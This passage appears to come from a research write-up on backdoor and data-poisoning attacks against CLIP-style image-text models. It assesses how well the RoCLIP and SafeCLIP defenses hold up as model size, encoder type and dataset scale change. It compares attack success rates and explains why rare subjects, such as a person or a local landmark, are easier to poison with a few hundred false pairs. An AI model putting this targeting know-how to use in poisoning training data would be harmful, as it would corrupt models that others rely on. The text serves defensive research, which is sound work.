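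Each backdoor success rate is measured on hundreds or thousands of test images, so it is a fairly precise estimate of how well the backdoor works in one model, but it is weak evidence of how often another training run would acquire it. Carlini and Terzis trained several models with 5 million parameters under the same conditions and got z-scores from 0.3 (practically no backdoor) to 5.4 (a strong one). The published tables for RoCLIP and SafeCLIP give one figure per attack, without a spread over repeated runs.

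These margins matter more for a widely used model, because an attacker can choose many targets and needs to succeed on only some of them. If the true success rate were 5%, an attacker with 100 targets would succeed on about five.

Repeating a run 32 times at 400 million pairs would take around 500,000 GPU-hours at the speeds above, which explains why nobody has done it. Testing more targets within one run takes much less compute. Three hundred targets with 1,000 captions each would be 300,000 pairs, or 0.075% of such a dataset. This could show whether a defense keeps targeted success in the low single digits, but not how much the results vary between runs.

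### Larger models and rare subjects

Models trained on large datasets are usually larger too. Carlini and Terzis found that backdoors worked more reliably in larger models, but cost kept them from testing models with more than 30 million parameters. Extending this trend to models with hundreds of millions of parameters is an extrapolation, though results for language models make it plausible.

The type of encoder matters too. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer on the same CC3M pairs, at the same poison rates for these attacks:

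| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Warp (WaNet) | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Label-consistent | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Blended | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Targeted | 100% | 100% |

The transformer was slightly less accurate on clean images, so it may have learned too little from 2.3 million pairs to pick up the warp. If so, the same attack could become stronger with more data, and stopping it on a small transformer is weak evidence that a defense would work at web scale. SafeCLIP was tested on a transformer only against targeted poisoning and the patch.

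More data should help the defenses with moderately rare subjects. In a sample of 1 million web pairs, Yao and colleagues found fewer than 30 suitable captions for more than half of ImageNet's classes. If a class had 30 captions in such a sample, RoCLIP's pool of 20,000 captions would contain 0.6 of them on average, so an image of that class would often be paired with a caption about something else. At the same frequency, 400 million pairs would contain 12,000 captions for that class. A pool that grows with the dataset would hold about 240 of them, but a fixed pool, which takes much less computation, would still average 0.6.

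Some subjects are rare in a dataset of any size. A subject that appears once in every 10 million pairs is probably missing from CC3M and would appear about 40 times in a dataset of 400 million. If an attacker posted 300 false pairs about that subject, they would outnumber the true pairs by more than seven to one. SafeCLIP's nearest-neighbor search would then mostly find other copies of the poisoned image, and RoCLIP would have few correct captions to pair with it.

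The published tests draw their target images at random from CC3M's validation set, so they mostly cover subjects with many clean pairs in the training data. An attacker may instead target a person, a small company's product or a local landmark that has few. Researchers could test whether the defenses protect these rarer subjects by choosing targets according to how often their subject appears in the data, starting with the 3 million pairs they already use.
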